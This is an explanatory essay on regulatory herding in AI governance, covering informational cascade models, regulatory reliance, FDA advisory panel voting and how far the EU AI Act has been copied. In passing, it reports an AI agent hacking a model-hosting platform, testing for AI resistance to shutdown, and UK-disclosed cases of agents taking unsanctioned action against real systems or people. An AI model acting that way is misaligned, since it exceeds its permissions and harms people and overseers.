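# Regulatory herding in AI: what happens when many authorities copy one authority's decisions

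## What is regulatory herding, and how does it differ from agreement?

Regulatory herding occurs when authorities adopt another authority's decision in place of their own judgment, so that many decisions depend on one assessment. Suppose an agency in one country tests a new AI model and clears it for use in hospitals. Agencies with the same legal task in nine other countries read the clearance, find it reasonable and approve the model without testing it. A year later, doctors notice that the model recommends dangerous doses when a patient's notes mix two languages. The first agency had tested it in only one language, and because the other nine relied on that test, hospitals in all ten countries now have the faulty model.

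The agency that ran the test is the leader, the authority that decides first or whose decision carries most weight. The other nine are followers, and they copied an approval, which is a decision that lets a particular product onto the market. Followers can also copy a ban, which forbids a product or a use, or a standard, which is a requirement that products have to meet. Copying a standard leaves more room for independent work, since the follower can still test each product itself, but followers can still repeat the leader's mistakes. If the nine agencies had run every test on the leader's list, they would have missed the same fault, because none of the tests involved a second language.

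### Five routes to the same decision

Ten governments can reach the same decision about an AI product in at least five ways, some of which involve no copying.

The most obvious is imitation, in which one government copies what another has done. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012), a review of research on how policies spread, recounts an extreme case. Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that the Venezuelan text referred to the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. Most imitation is more sensible. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, foreign governments often copy EU regulations because they believe the same approach might meet their own goals.

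Reliance is a formal practice in which one authority gives weight to another's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision. Medical device regulators do this routinely. In its *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), IMDRF, an international forum of these regulators, describes how much the practice varies. In Singapore, a manufacturer whose device already has approval from a recognised foreign regulator can submit proof of that approval and a summary of the technical documents. The Singaporean authority then does a shortened review, may ask for more information and makes the final decision. Under what IMDRF calls recognition, an authority accepts the foreign decision with minimal or no review. Australia and the United Kingdom have such an arrangement. Regulators can also divide the work. In one programme, a single audit of a device manufacturer serves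 several countries.

A rule can spread without a second government adopting it. After California tightened its limits on car emissions in the 1970s, manufacturers had to comply or lose a large market. Such a firm may find it cheapest to build one product to the strictest rule and sell it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European case the Brussels effect. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) explains that this effect depends, among other things, on the product being hard to split into a version for the EU and a version for everyone else. The effect is de facto when firms apply the rules abroad, and becomes de jure when other governments write the same rules into law, partly because firms that already comply lobby for them.

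A government may also have power over the developer. If the country where a company trains its model orders the company to withdraw it, hospitals in nine other countries lose the model too, whatever their own regulators think of it. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) uses the term "imposition" for cases where a powerful state or institution forces a government to adopt a policy. Control of supply goes further, because it affects other countries without their governments having to adopt anything.

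Finally, the authorities may all be reacting to a common shock, an event that each responds to separately. Holzinger and Knill compare this to people opening umbrellas in a rainstorm. In July 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If ten governments had restricted AI agents the following week, the hack alone could have explained their decisions.

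### The test for herding

Economists have also had to distinguish herding from agreement among investors. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, define an investor as herding if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but doesn't invest after learning that they declined, or the reverse. By the same test, a regulator that follows another's decision is herding if it would have decided differently on its own evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma use the term "spurious herding" for behavior that only looks like herding. For example, if interest rates jump and a thousand investors sell their shares, each may be responding only to the rates.

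Imitation and reliance can both meet the test for herding. Reliance meets it most easily in the form of recognition, where the follower does little or no checking that could have changed its decision. A regulator that uses a foreign report as one input, and overrules it when its own findings conflict with it, is not herding. The de facto Brussels effect is not herding because no second authority decides anything, and control of supply is not herding because it takes effect without the other countries' consent. Both can still spread one government's mistake to other countries. Authorities responding to a common shock are not herding either, since they would have acted the same way without seeing one another.

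An authority's own evidence can include evidence from abroad. Gilardi gives the example of policymakers considering a smoking ban who compare cigarette consumption before and after bans in other countries. These policymakers are learning from results, whereas a ministry that adopts the ban because its neighbours have one, without looking at the consumption figures, is deferring to its neighbours' decisions.

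The test has two weaknesses. First, a follower that never examined the product has no evidence of its own, so we can only estimate what a competent review would have found. Often the review would have agreed with the leader, so copying did not change the decision, although the follower would have copied a mistake just as readily. Second, the test includes some cases that are not herding. A government that loosens its rules after a neighbour does, for fear of losing firms to it, would have decided otherwise on the safety evidence alone. But it has made its own calculation about jobs and investment, and has not adopted the neighbour's view of safety. Holzinger and Knill treat this separately, as regulatory competition.

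Harmonisation by treaty also differs from herding, although it produces identical rules by design. Governments negotiate a text, and those that accept it are legally bound by it. Each negotiating state has a chance to put its own judgment into the text before it binds anyone. That chance depends on who takes part in the negotiations. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. None was African, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), and Cameroon and Ghana joined the negotiating committee as observers only after it had adopted the text. A country that signed such a treaty later, without weighing its terms, would look much like a follower.

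Sharing rules is also different from sharing decisions. Two countries with identical standards may each insist on testing every product themselves, while two with quite different laws may accept each other's approvals. IMDRF notes that convergence, its term for the voluntary alignment of requirements over time, does not oblige anyone to accept anyone else's decisions.

Copying is harder to distinguish from independent agreement in practice than in theory. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may even be impossible among investors, because so many things influence a decision at once. To detect copying in laws, political scientists model each country's policy in a given year as depending on domestic conditions, international pressures and a "spatial lag", which is a weighted average of what other countries had done, usually a year earlier. They choose the weights based on which countries they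 think influence one another, such as neighbours or rivals for the same export markets. If the lag still predicts the policy after accounting for the other factors, the countries are probably influencing one another. One study that Gilardi describes applied this method to economic policy in 182 countries and found that a country was more likely to change its policy when its competitors for capital, or countries sharing its religion, had made similar changes. However, an unmeasured shock that hits linked countries together can produce the same pattern.

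AI laws are mostly too few and too new for that method, so documents that trace influence are better evidence. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists in which governments record their AI systems, treats similar timing and formats only as a reason to look further. Governments with similar administrative problems may design similar lists. Showing that one government influenced another requires evidence of a link, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or membership of the same professional network.

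### Two errors, and errors in common

Copying can spread a regulator's error whether it approved something unsafe or refused something safe. The hospital model was a wrong approval. If the leader had instead rejected a sound model because of a faulty test, and the nine had followed, patients in ten countries would have gone without it. Probably nobody would have noticed, because no hospital would have seen patients get better with it. In the economists' model of an informational cascade, where it is rational for each decision-maker to follow earlier decisions and ignore its own evidence, everyone may end up accepting a bad investment or rejecting a good one.

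A correlated error is a mistake that several authorities make together because their decisions share a source, often but not necessarily a leader's decision. Dorn's *Regulatory herding versus democratic diversity* uses the phrase "regulatory herding" about financial regulators. It distinguishes herding, which is deliberate copying, from "crowding", in which people who depend on the same information and tools reach similar decisions in parallel. In Dorn's account, regulators crowded in the years before the 2007 financial crisis. Their models of the market were wrong, and so alike that the same basic business model could spread widely.

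Almada uses the term "regulatory monocultures" for a related worry about AI law, that many different laws may rest on the same few concepts and fail together when the technology changes. The AI Act's definition of "AI system", for example, drew on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Similarly, ten agencies that had never read one another's decisions would all miss the same problems if they relied on the same testing software.

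### Who regulates and tests AI models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the law most often discussed as a possible model for others. It applies the method of product safety law to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It sorts AI by risk, banning a small set of particularly harmful uses, placing strict duties on narrowly defined high-risk uses, and setting light requirements for most other AI. The duties fall on providers, such as the developer of a tool that screens job applications, and on deployers, such as a bank that uses the tool, according to *Scope and objectives*, an explanatory page from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. It exempts military and national security systems, and research before a product's release.

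The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It describes these models as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Companies can build one such model into many products, including a tutoring app, a coding tool and a hospital system. Schwab and colleagues note that the model's dangerous capabilities are not visible from any single one of those uses, which is the argument for regulating the model as well as the products.

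Enforcement of the rules for these models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in an amendment that took effect in July, according to the business federation FEDIL.

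Several governments have also set up institutes that test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and for behaviour such as resisting shutdown. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But an institute's finding is usually not a regulatory decision. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including the EU, governments gave almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on what they find. A ministry or regulator has to act instead, and it may be in another country, reading the same report as other authorities.

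Few countries could do the testing alone. The most capable systems, called frontier models, come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues write that other governments must deal with developers they cannot license or tax. Much of the information about what a model can do stays with the company that built it. Almada adds that many countries may lack the technical and legal expertise to apply rules like the EU's even if they wanted to. Even the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in the week before its new powers began, Stan reported. No other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample places a binding duty on a model's developer to have it evaluated.

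## Why would a regulator copy instead of judging for itself?

A regulator may copy because it thinks another authority knows more, because its own review would cost too much, because it will take less blame for a mistake that others made too, or because the public is alarmed and wants action. Economists have worked out the first motive in the most detail. They have shown that competent, honest regulators who reason correctly from what they can see may still make the same mistake by copying one another.

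### How an informational cascade starts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence they had. One of their examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. The referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so the earlier rejection is a reason to lean towards rejecting it too.

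The same model applies to regulators. Suppose a new AI system is as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone tests it. Each regulator runs its own test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and then approves or refuses the system. The tests are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in the next more likely. If a regulator thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it decides by tossing a coin.

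The first regulator has only its own test result to rely on. It applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the starting probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing this result if that possibility were true, then comparing the two products. After a favourable test, "safe" gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and "unsafe" gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability that the model is safe is therefore 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%, and the regulator approves it.

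The second regulator sees the approval and can work out that the first test was favourable. If its own test is also favourable, it approves. If its own test is unfavourable, the two results cancel out, the probability returns to 50%, and the regulator tosses a coin.

Now suppose that both have approved, and the third regulator's test comes out unfavourable. It knows that the first test was favourable. The second approval is weaker evidence, because a coin toss may have produced it. If the model is safe, the second regulator had an 85% chance of approving: 70% for a favourable test, plus half of the remaining 30%. If the model is unsafe, that chance was 65%. The third regulator combines all this with its own unfavourable result:

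- Safe: 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.1785
- Unsafe: 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.1365

The model still has about a 57% chance of being safe, so the third regulator approves it despite its own unfavourable test. It would also have approved after a favourable test, so nobody can infer the test result from its decision. The fourth regulator and every one after it are therefore in the same position as the third. This is an informational cascade, and in the basic model of cascades it never ends.

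Cascades start quickly. If the model is in fact safe, there is a 59.5% chance that the first two regulators both approve it, and a 19.5% chance that they both refuse it. In the other 21% of cases they disagree, and the third regulator decides as if it were the first. After four regulators have decided, there is only about a 4% chance that no cascade has begun. Since the right cascade is about three times as likely to start as the wrong one, a long sequence of regulators settles on the right answer about 75% of the time. If each regulator is right with probability *p*, the chance of settling on the right answer is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

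A regulator working alone would have been right 70% of the time, so the sequence does little better than its first member. Nine regulators who tested the model without seeing one another's decisions and then took a majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the decisions in the cascade don't reveal most of it.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out knowing that there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, so she relies on the 51% chance and goes to A as well. The third person learns nothing from her choice and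 does the same. All one hundred end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to the people after her a "herd externality". None of that harm falls on her, because A was her best guess.

### How much nine approvals are worth

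In a cascade that began with the first two regulators, the odds that the model is safe are about three to one after nine approvals, the same as after two, because the last seven add no evidence. A tenth regulator that mistook the nine approvals for independent favourable tests would estimate the odds at about 2,000 to one.

This also makes cascades easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single piece of public evidence, even one slightly weaker than a regulator's own test, can make the next regulator use its own findings again. In their calculations, a sequence of 1,000 people who are each right 75% of the time ends in the right cascade 81% of the time if there is no public evidence. An average of one extra public test result along the way raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. For AI products, approvals are probably easier to correct this way than refusals,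 because hospitals learn nothing about a model they can't use.

The model assumes that regulators see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. If each published its test results and the others read them, contrary results would pile up and eventually change the decision. Many real regulators publish their reasons, but they may leave out whatever the developer treats as confidential. The model also allows only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one, because small differences in what they do reveal what they know. A regulator that approves a product with tight conditions tells the others more than one that just approves it.

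### When one regulator is better informed

Regulators are rarely equals. Suppose the first one is now a leader with a large staff and good access to the developer, and it is right 85% of the time. It approves the model. Eight followers then each run a test that is right 70% of the time. The table shows how likely the approval is to be right once a follower takes unfavourable tests into account.

| Evidence | Chance that the leader is right |
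|---|---|
| The leader's approval alone | 85% |
| The approval and one unfavourable test | 71% |
| The approval and two unfavourable tests | 51% |
| The approval and three unfavourable tests | 31% |

A follower whose own test is unfavourable should still approve, because the leader has a 71% chance of being right. Even two followers' unfavourable results combined would not quite outweigh the leader's approval. So the first follower copies the leader whatever its own test showed, and the other seven do the same. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove the general result that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone who decides later copies them.

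All nine regulators are then right 85% of the time. If they had pooled all nine results and given the leader's its proper extra weight, they would have been right about 92% of the time. Out of 100 such models, the leader gets 15 wrong. In about eight of those 15 cases, at least six of the eight followers' tests give the right answer, which is enough to overturn the leader. In about one of the other 85 cases, the followers' tests would overturn a correct decision. Pooling would therefore produce about seven more correct decisions per 100 models, but regulators that herd lose this entire gain because the followers never reveal their test results.

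A leader that is only slightly better than its followers does the most needless damage. If the leader is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second regulator copies it, and so does everyone after, so they are all right 71% of the time. If the leader is right only 69% of the time, the second regulator follows its own test, and the third can infer that test's result from the second's decision. The third regulator can then follow the majority of the three tests and be right about 78% of the time, so it and every later regulator are better off with the slightly worse leader.

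The best-informed regulator should ideally go last, since it could break a mistaken cascade that the others had started. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that this would happen by itself. Everyone gains by waiting to see what others do, but the best-informed gain the least, so they tend to go first.

### Evidence from courts and expert panels

It is hard to establish whether officials behave like this, for the same reasons that it is hard to tell herding from agreement. The best evidence comes from bodies in which several people or courts answer the same question in a known order.

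US federal appeals courts, for example, each cover their own region, and their rulings may persuade the other appeals courts but don't bind them. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models these courts as trying to work out how the Supreme Court would read the law. Each court has some private information and can see earlier rulings by other appeals courts. As the rulings accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own reading. In the paper's real-world example, six appeals courts found a basic provision of a federal law constitutional before the Supreme Court struck it down.

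If six courts had judged independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, all six would have been wrong in fewer than one in a thousand cases. That doesn't prove they copied each other, because they may all have misread the same earlier precedents, and Daughety and Reinganum picked the case because it fits their model. Their more useful point may be that herding makes errors harder to correct. The Supreme Court seldom reviews a question on which the lower courts agree, so a herd that settles on the wrong answer removes the disagreement that would have drawn attention to it. National regulators have no court above them all.

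A change in voting at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is closer to an experiment. When the agency faces a difficult decision on a new drug, it may ask a panel of outside experts for an advisory vote on questions such as whether the drug is effective. Panel members used to vote aloud, one after another. In 1999, when the chairman asked one member to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx, the member replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In August 2007 the FDA switched to electronic voting, in which everyone votes at once and explains the vote afterwards. The agency cited Banerjee's paper as one reason for the change.

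*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) estimates that about half of the panel members it studied were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. The paper analyses 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Members were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted sequentially and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. That gap could also have arisen if questions were easier before 2007, when voting was sequential, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how members vote. The model uses the simultaneous votes to estimate how members decide when they cannot see one another's choices, and the order of the sequential votes to estimate how much earlier votes swayed later ones.

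Far fewer actually did so. About 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently without seeing the others. Usually, the member already agreed with the earlier votes or held too firm a view to be swayed by them. But a few herd votes can make a panel look much more united. When Newham and Midjord simulated panels facing an evenly balanced question, 25% of panels were unanimous when members voted in sequence, compared with 9% when they voted simultaneously. Temporary members were more willing to follow than regular ones (55% compared with 38%). If countries behave like panel members, regulators that seldom handle AI models will probably copy the most.

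*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later study of the same change, suggests that seeing earlier votes was only part of the problem. It covers 1,091 voting questions from 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016. Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch. The researchers also measured the breadth of discussion before each vote from the spread of meanings among the words in the transcripts. Discussions became broader after the switch, which accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity. Their explanation is that members who expect to see one another's votes have less reason to question one another beforehand. After 2007, the share of questions that members addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Vote herding may still explain the rest of the fall in unanimity. The estimate of that effect is not small, but it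 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The panels' advice may also have improved. Among drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% of those from before the switch were later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% of those from after it. These figures reflect only 11 withdrawals, and problems with the newer drugs have had less time to appear. The share of drugs that needed a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, fell further, from 33% to 9%. The panels did not become stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after. However, every panel switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and other changes at the FDA around 2007 could have contributed. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) finds that deliberation makes FDA panels' decisions more accurate, but that changing the rules of deliberation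 or the membership does not uniformly improve outcomes.

The FDA's experts sat in one room with the same briefing papers. Regulators in different countries have less in common, so their judgments could be more independent. But they could also rely on each other more if a foreign decision is the only information they have.

### The cost of a review

In the cascade model, every regulator has already run its own test and only has to decide whether to act on the result. In practice tests cost money, and the leader example shows why a follower might not pay for one. The follower would make the same decision whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it.

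Swank and Visser (2006), in *The Consequences of Endogenizing Information*, examine two people who decide in turn on a public project and must each spend resources to learn about it. They find that under these conditions a free-rider problem replaces the herding problem. This is worse in one respect, because a follower that never ran a test has no result to turn to when something goes wrong, while one that ran a test and ignored it still does. Without the follower's result, no one can achieve the 92% accuracy that pooling offered.

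There is direct evidence of how much regulators borrow from each other's rules, as opposed to their tests. *Regulatory Diffusion*, by the law professors Jennifer Nou and Julian Nyarko, covers two decades of US federal agency rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *Analyzing Regulatory Diffusion*, an algorithm split the rules into paragraphs and scored each from 0 to 1 for similarity to other agencies' text. Scores above 0.5 counted as reuse. The share of reused paragraphs rose from under 3% in 2000 to over 10% in 2020. Agencies copied the most paragraphs from the Treasury, but more agencies copied from the Department of Justice than from any other.

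Reuse jumped in 2017, the first year of the Trump administration, even though agencies were issuing fewer new rules. Nou and Nyarko suggest that staff shortages and vacancies may be the reason, which would fit the idea that regulators copy when they lack the resources to do the work themselves. But agencies sometimes use the same text because Congress or the president orders them to, or because lobbyists propose the same wording to several of them.

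Regulators can have mixed reasons for copying. In 1980 the Department of Education issued rules against sex discrimination in education, and two decades later 21 other agencies copied most of them. The agencies cited the public participation and congressional approval behind the original rules, the department's leading role in enforcement, the public's familiarity with the text, and the value of consistency. Some of these are reasons to think the rules were good, but familiarity and consistency are reasons to copy even a mediocre rule, because people who have to comply with 22 agencies are better off with one text than with 22.

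Copied wording can take a long time to fix. In the 2000s, several agencies adopted rules that let religious organisations receive federal grants, but not for "inherently religious" activities. In 2010 a presidential advisory council recommended dropping the phrase because it did not make clear what the government could pay for. President Obama used "explicitly religious" instead in an executive order the same year. Nine large agencies changed their rules together in 2016, and others followed a year later.

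Shared text is weaker evidence of herding than a herd vote on an FDA panel, because an agency may examine a paragraph closely, agree with it and see no reason to rewrite it. Nou and Nyarko's figures also come from agencies within one government, under one president. They show that even well-funded agencies commonly copy regulatory text, but not how often they do so instead of judging for themselves.

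### Safety from blame

An official who approves a dangerous product alone has to explain why. If nine other countries approved it too, the official can say that everyone made the same mistake. Economists call copying for this reason reputational herding.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed how concern for reputation can lead investment managers to imitate one another and ignore valuable information of their own. In the model, the people who judge managers can't tell which ones are able. Even able managers can't predict every outcome, but they tend to get the same information, whereas the others get unrelated noise, so two managers who agree look more able than two who differ. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarises the result: for any given outcome, a manager gets a better evaluation for having made the same choice as the others, including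 when the investment fails and they share the blame.

Concern for reputation can produce herding even when able people's evidence is no more alike than anyone else's. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, show that its result does not depend on able people seeing the same evidence, except in degenerate cases. That assumption seems restrictive and may not fit regulators.

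Mistakes can be harder to correct when regulators copy to avoid blame than when they copy for information. A regulator in a cascade wants to be right, so a little new evidence can change its mind. A regulator that is avoiding blame may already believe that the others are wrong and copy them anyway. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity that rests on sanctions grows more robust as more people join, whereas a cascade stays as fragile as it was at the start. If fear of blame keeps regulators in line, the tenth approval makes it harder for the eleventh regulator to refuse, even though it adds no information about the product.

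Some evidence suggests that officials follow one another for this reason. *Herding Among Bureaucrats* (Boskovic, Byrne and Magesan, 2012) studied officials who gave expert opinions on whether public health insurance should cover particular drugs. It tested whether they herded because they learned from one another or because they feared for their careers if they opposed the consensus and turned out to be wrong. It found robust evidence that career concerns were an important source of herding. The officials' work is closer to regulation than investment is, although it concerned what to pay for, not what to allow on the market. They were also individuals with colleagues and careers. It is less certain whether a whole agency fears standing apart from foreign agencies in the same way, although the people who sign its decisions also have careers.

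### Public alarm

Officials also answer to the public, whose beliefs can cascade too. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007; first published in 1999) builds on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event more likely the more easily they can think of an example. A striking event gets people talking about a danger. The talk makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so it seems more plausible and people talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

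In an availability cascade, some people come to believe in a danger because others seem to. Others have doubts but keep quiet or join in because they want approval. Activists, companies and politicians can deliberately set off a cascade by drawing attention to well-chosen cases. Someone who knows little about a risk has good reason to listen to others, but cascades can still lead to serious errors. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the scares over Love Canal, a chemical waste site in New York State, and Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples.

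A foreign ban can add to such alarm. Suppose one country bans an AI companion app after a teenager's death. Parents elsewhere hear of the ban and reasonably infer that a competent authority found the app dangerous. They then press their own government to ban it too, whatever its regulator thinks. If the death alone would have led that government to act, both governments were reacting to a common shock. If it acted only because the ban had frightened its voters, the first government's decision has replaced the second regulator's judgment, even though that regulator may never have changed its mind.

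Kuran and Sunstein think some such campaigns are useful because they overcome public indifference and force governments to face problems they have neglected for years. An alarm that spreads across borders can do the same. But the strength of public alarm is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because most alarmed people learned of the danger from one another.

### When copying a better-informed leader is sensible

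A small regulator could reasonably argue that it should defer to a large one. In the leader example, the small regulator is right 70% of the time when it judges for itself and 85% of the time when it copies. Judging for itself would double its error rate, from 15% to 30%. Its citizens would suffer the effects of the extra mistakes, while the knowledge gained would mostly benefit other countries.

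Copying is the right choice for an individual regulator as long as the leader is more accurate on that regulator's own case. An overall accuracy of 85% doesn't guarantee this. The leader in the hospital example tested its model in one language. If its approval is right only 65% of the time for hospitals whose notes mix two languages, a follower whose own test is right 70% of the time for those hospitals should trust its own result. Followers also need good reason to think the leader is more accurate. A regulator may lead because it is large or because it decided first, and neither makes it accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that unsure people often rely on status and other outward signs of expertise.

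The objection is also right for small groups. With one or two followers, pooling results would never have overturned the leader's decision, so copying loses no accuracy. Copying starts to lose accuracy with a third follower. A leader and three followers who pooled their results would be right about 88% of the time, compared with about 92% for a leader and eight followers. Copying also loses less when the leader is very good. If the leader is right 95% of the time, pooling with the same eight followers raises accuracy only to about 97%, which might not justify eight more reviews. And if the followers would have used the leader's data and testing software, their results would have added less than these figures suggest.

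In the remaining case, there are many followers, the leader is good but far from perfect, and the followers could find out things that it cannot, such as how a model performs in their own languages and hospitals. Each follower is still right to adopt the leader's decision, but if they only copy, the group loses their evidence. A follower can prevent this by publishing its own test results while still adopting the decision. Once three followers had published unfavourable results and none had published favourable ones, the next regulator would have good reason to refuse.

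## Has the EU AI Act been copied?

Few governments have copied the EU AI Act, and the closest copies are mostly bills that parliaments have not passed. European officials had hoped more countries would follow, largely because many had already written data protection laws like Europe's. The Council, which represents the EU's member states, announced that the Act "can set a global standard" (quoted in Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

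### How the EU's privacy rules spread

Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can export its rules without treaties or the cooperation of other countries. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), she gives five conditions for this, including a market too large and rich for global companies to leave, regulators with the expertise and power to enforce the rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. Strictness matters because a product that meets the strictest rule will usually be legal elsewhere.

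The other two conditions concern what the EU regulates. First, it must be something that can't move away. Investors can move their capital abroad if they dislike the financial rules, but a company that wants to sell to people in the EU has to follow EU rules. Second, it must be non-divisible, meaning that a company finds it impossible or too expensive to treat Europe differently from everywhere else. For example, two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another.

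These conditions explain why companies apply EU rules abroad, the de facto effect. Governments have further reasons to write the same rules into law, the de jure effect. Bradford points out that EU laws are precise, detailed and available in many languages, so a country with few skilled officials can copy them easily. Such countries can "outsource their regulatory pursuits to a more resourceful and experienced agency". A government that did this without checking whether the rules suited its own country would be herding.

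The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, is the model case of other countries copying an EU law. Greenleaf counted 76 countries with data privacy laws in 2011 and 132 by 2019, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* gives the total as of March 2025. The 2025 total is weak evidence of the GDPR's influence, because the number was already growing quickly. The content of the laws is better evidence. Greenleaf told MLex that the GDPR is generally the most important single influence on a country's new or revised law, although countries differ a great deal in which parts they copy.

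Countries also had something to gain from copying the GDPR, while the AI Act offers them no comparable reward. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a country only if it considers that country's protections adequate. The Center for European Policy Analysis, which mapped the GDPR's spread, lists the wish to keep data flowing with Europe as one reason for copying, alongside a shared concern about privacy. Albania's parliament, for instance, explicitly stated that its 2024 law aligns with the GDPR.

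### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of it would spread through both companies and governments. They expected companies to apply the rules abroad mainly for high-risk products, which they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The products they thought most likely to follow EU rules abroad included medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal tools. They thought credit scoring and many government systems were less likely to do so, because developers already tailor these to a region.

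Their argument depended on what they called "early forking". If a rule affects a decision that engineers make at the start of a project, such as what data to collect, a company that wants a separate version for Europe has to build and maintain two products from that point on. Selling the European version everywhere may be cheaper.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's major trading partners to be the governments most likely to copy its rules, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. They also saw a significant chance that the requirements for high-risk systems would become the international gold standard. The proposal they studied had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which the EU added after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

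Four years later, the prediction about governments looks too optimistic. The United Kingdom prefers guidance for each sector, and Switzerland has rejected the Act's approach in favour of narrower changes to existing laws, according to Anda Bologa of CEPA. Norway is writing the Act into its own law, but as a member of the European Economic Area it takes on the EU's single-market rules by treaty. The United States has no general federal AI law.

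Bologa attributes this partly to the complexity of the text, which even EU lawyers struggle with. The Act also puts much of the cost on companies before they have sold anything, while Japan and the UK let them release a product and monitor it afterwards. In *The EU AI Act in a global perspective*, Almada (2026) adds that copying the Act might be neither necessary nor sufficient for most countries to deal with local concerns.

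The prediction about high-risk products remains untested. The EU has postponed the duties for those products, so companies have not yet had to decide whether to apply them abroad.

### What twenty jurisdictions took from the Act

The most detailed evidence on governments comes from Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. None of the jurisdictions is home to a frontier developer. They include the EU and countries such as Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China. The researchers included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or dealt with a risk specific to it. They extracted most of the records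 with a language model's help and checked each record against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

Researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU accounts for 26 of those. Brazil comes second with 18, which come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules rather than from copying the AI Act. Its general AI bill has not passed. The UK has 12, all from an online safety law and a crime and policing law, and none of them puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

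Guidance can have more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The 22% figure therefore probably understates how many of these provisions affect what companies do. But a government that relies on guidance has still not copied the Act's binding duties.

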